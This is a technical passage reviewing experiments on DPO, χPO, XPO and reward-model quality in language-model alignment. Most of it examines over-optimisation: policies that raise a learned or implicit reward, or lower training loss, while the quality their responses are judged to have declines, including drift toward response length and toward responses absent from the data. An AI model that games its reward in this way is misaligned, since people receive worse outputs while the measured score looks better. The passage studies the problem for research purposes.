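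Chen and colleagues conclude that training stops far from the theoretical optimum. They may be right, but the dialogue data have only one rater per pair, so nobody can calculate how the optimum would rank the responses. If labellers prefer the better response 73% of the time and c is 50, even the exact optimum at β = 0.1 ranks the pair wrongly. The AlpacaFarm comparison does have a theoretical optimum to compare against, but it doesn't control training as the dialogue runs do.

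Even with both, ranking accuracy would be a poor guide to ε_fit. With β = 0.1, c = 20 and a true reward gap of 2.05, the optimum barely ranks the pair correctly. A policy with an implicit reward gap of 1.95 ranks it wrongly, although its expected loss is only 0.0005 above the minimum. If the reference had already ranked the pair correctly, an untrained policy would too, despite an excess loss of 0.34.

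### When the loss improves and the responses get worse

Chen and colleagues also had a GPT-4 judge rate the Pythia model's responses to 500 training prompts. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later in the same epoch (one pass over the data), win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and test loss kept falling.

This pattern is consistent with the bounds, because the coverage factor √C can grow faster than the average error on the data shrinks. It could also arise if the judge's preferences differ from the labellers'.

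Researchers call the pattern over-optimisation and first described it for RLHF with a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that it also occurs without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (a similar method with a hinge loss). They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

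As the KL divergence from the reference grew, win rates rose and then fell for all three methods. Runs with a weak KL penalty often did best after a quarter of an epoch. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference and declined almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

With d = √KL(π‖π_ref), Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula from the earlier work on RLHF,

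d · (a − b·log d),

where a and b are constants. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well. If the formula describes the gain over the reference model, setting its derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. The whole gain has disappeared at log d = a/b, where the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

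Comparing runs with different β reveals little about solver error, because β changes the optimum of the training objective. The decline in summary quality as training continued within one epoch is more informative. Each comparison appears only once in an epoch, so repeated fitting of the same noisy labels cannot explain the decline.

The training loss had little relation to the win rate, and the accuracy of the implicit reward also had little relation to it for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak link between accuracy and win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. Rafailov and colleagues explain part of this with an example where ε_fit is zero. The data contain two comparisons of y₁ and y₂, with each preferred once, and none involving y₃. With a uniform reference, every policy that gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability minimises the DPO loss, including one that gives y₃ a probability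 of 98%. They also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference in an artificial decision tree, and all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data.

Some evidence also suggests misspecification. When Rafailov and colleagues regressed the implicit reward on response length, length explained more of the variation for the smallest model than for the larger ones, and more under a strong KL penalty than under a weak one. Models that are small or trained under a strong KL penalty therefore behave a little like the length-only reward discussed earlier. But penalising length during training did not stop over-optimisation, so length is not the only cause.

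*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimisation to the mismatch between the responses in the data and those of the trained policy. Its method repeatedly adjusts the reward model to the current policy's responses without collecting new labels, and reached a higher final reward than standard PPO.

The paper also claims that standard RLHF may miss the optimum even with unlimited data and training. This can happen only if the reward model is misspecified or the data lack coverage, since unlimited labels would otherwise recover r*. The gain from reweighting would then suggest that reward models are misspecified in practice, though with finite data it could also come from reducing statistical error where accuracy matters most for the policy.

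### χPO and DPO with more passes over the same data

Huang and colleagues come closer to varying only the fit. They trained Pythia-1b on the Reddit summarisation data for one, two or four epochs, using either χPO or DPO and keeping the other settings the same. They then used GPT-4o to compare the final models with a baseline. The table shows average win rates and standard errors over three seeds.

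| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

DPO got worse with every extra epoch at both values of β. In a separate record of two-epoch training, DPO peaked after about half an epoch, while χPO improved smoothly and then levelled off.

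The difference between the methods fits the theory behind χPO. For rewards with range 1 and β = 0.005, the earlier limits on density ratios are about 201 for χPO and e²⁰⁰ for DPO. At the same β, the trained χPO models also stayed much closer to the reference in KL divergence than the DPO models did.

That puts DPO at somewhat of a disadvantage in comparisons at equal β, because it needs a larger β to constrain the model as much. In each method's best setting, the win rates are 56.5% and 55.8%, a difference well within the noise. χPO's advantage in this experiment is that a poor choice of β or training length does less damage.

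At β = 0.05, however, its win rate still fell by eight points between the second and fourth epochs. The theorem assumes exact maximisation on the training data, and four epochs should come closer to that than two. The win rate may have fallen because longer training produced very large implicit rewards, which the theorem rules out by assumption. The number of epochs is also only a rough proxy for ε_fit, because changing it can change the learning-rate schedule.

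A falling win rate does not contradict the theorem, because the bound is far too loose for this result to violate it. Counting every setting of a billion 16-bit parameters as a separate policy gives a log N of about 11 billion. With 100,000 pairs, the term 2·log(N/δ)/n is about 220,000, and the bound exceeds any plausible reward range. Finer measures of complexity would give smaller numbers, but the experiment tests the idea behind χPO rather than its guarantee.

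### Exploration and uncertainty in small tests

The three-round test of XPO described earlier also gives scores after each round. Iterative DPO is XPO without the exploration bonus. The starting model scored 73.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Round | Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Iterative DPO | 23.3 | 19.2 | 77.8 |
| 1 | XPO | 22.1 | 18.7 | 76.6 |
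| 2 | Iterative DPO | 23.7 | 20.1 | 72.1 |
| 2 | XPO | 24.7 | 23.2 | 75.5 |
| 3 | Iterative DPO | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| 3 | XPO | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |

XPO was slightly behind after the first round and ahead after the second. The third round had no bonus, so the scores after the second are the most direct evidence for the bonus. XPO then led by 1.0 point on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.1 points on Arena-Hard, which is no more than a change of random seed can produce. XPO did avoid the loss of mathematical ability that occurred with iterative DPO.

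Another model, trained from the same starting point on pairs made from the best and worst of eight responses, scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. Its training used four times as many generated responses. Drawing more samples is a crude way to explore, but the results were competitive here.

The test doesn't show how much solver error weakened the bonus. It also used three large batches, while the theorem describes many rounds with one pair each.

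The algorithms built on the uncertainty measure Γ are even harder to test, because language-model implementations use substitutes for Γ. Researchers found that one of these, the mean of five reward models' scores minus their variance, substantially reduced over-optimisation for PPO and best-of-n sampling.

A higher final score supports the ensemble as a heuristic, but it can't establish that the penalty is as large as the theorem requires. For the online algorithm, a better final model doesn't show that the exploring policy came close to maximum uncertainty, so its shortfall ε_exp remains unknown.

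### How quickly a policy climbs its reward

The evidence on ε_opt comes from experiments that separate the reward from the optimiser. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how training speed is affected by the variance of r̂ over responses drawn from the current policy for each prompt. If r̂ gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to generate, the gradient is small.

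The theorem shows that raising any expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance at the start of training. It covers general token-by-token policies but assumes exact gradients and very small steps. The proof shows that when the gradient is small, the higher derivatives are small too, which rules out the gradient soon growing.

Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, so they could measure every policy's true value. They relabelled UltraFeedback with ArmoRM and trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback responses and responses from the starting policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences in the true reward without changing its ranking of responses. The table shows five of the seven rewards, normalised to the same scale.

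| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then optimised the policy for six epochs with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that needs less computation than PPO, and repeated each run three times. Training on the compressed reward raised true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward raised true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the learned rewards stopped producing gains sooner than the true reward did, and sometimes true reward began to fall.

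The run trained on the true reward gives the clearest evidence here about ε_opt, because its entire shortfall from the maximum of J is ε_opt. When a policy trained on a learned reward has a higher J at the same epoch, the difference is a lower bound on the true-reward run's ε_opt. However, the reported lead is in true reward, and the lead in J could be smaller because the policy trained on the learned reward may also have moved further from the reference. The full size of ε_opt is unknown because the experiment does not estimate the maximum of J.

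The result for the compressed reward is harder to interpret because compression slows optimisation but, with a positive KL weight, also changes the Gibbs policy, generally bringing it closer to the reference. The gain may therefore be small partly because the target policy itself is closer to the reference.

Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training after one epoch, and at 0.83 with the rise in true reward. The average of variance and accuracy predicted true reward better, with a correlation of 0.94. The rank correlation between variance and true reward was 0.71, but with only six models, a value at least that far from zero would arise by chance about 14% of the time.

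The results agree with the direction of the theorem but do not test its rate. All else equal, the lower bound on training time changes by a factor of only about 1.8 between the highest and lowest variances in the table. Training also used sampled gradients. Razin and colleagues also prove that training with an accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than with an inaccurate one, but only for policies with a separate parameter for every response.

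In another experiment, they trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models on four public reward models. The best reward model depended on the starting policy. The one with the lowest benchmark accuracy had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it produced the largest rise in its own score but, because of its errors, not the largest rise in true reward. A low ε_opt therefore does little to ensure high true reward when the reward model is poor.

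A clean test of the bounds would hold the preference data and the learned reward fixed, vary how accurately the policy is optimised, and judge the results independently of that reward. No experiment published in 2026 seems to do all of this. *OR Else* (2026) comes close by comparing policy optimisers under one frozen reward model, trained on 8,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. The runs lasted 500 steps, used three seeds, and changed only about four million parameters. The outcome measure was the final score from the same reward model, which agreed with the labels on only 60–61% of pairs. Such scores can show that one optimiser reached a higher learned reward than another, but not whether people would prefer its responses.
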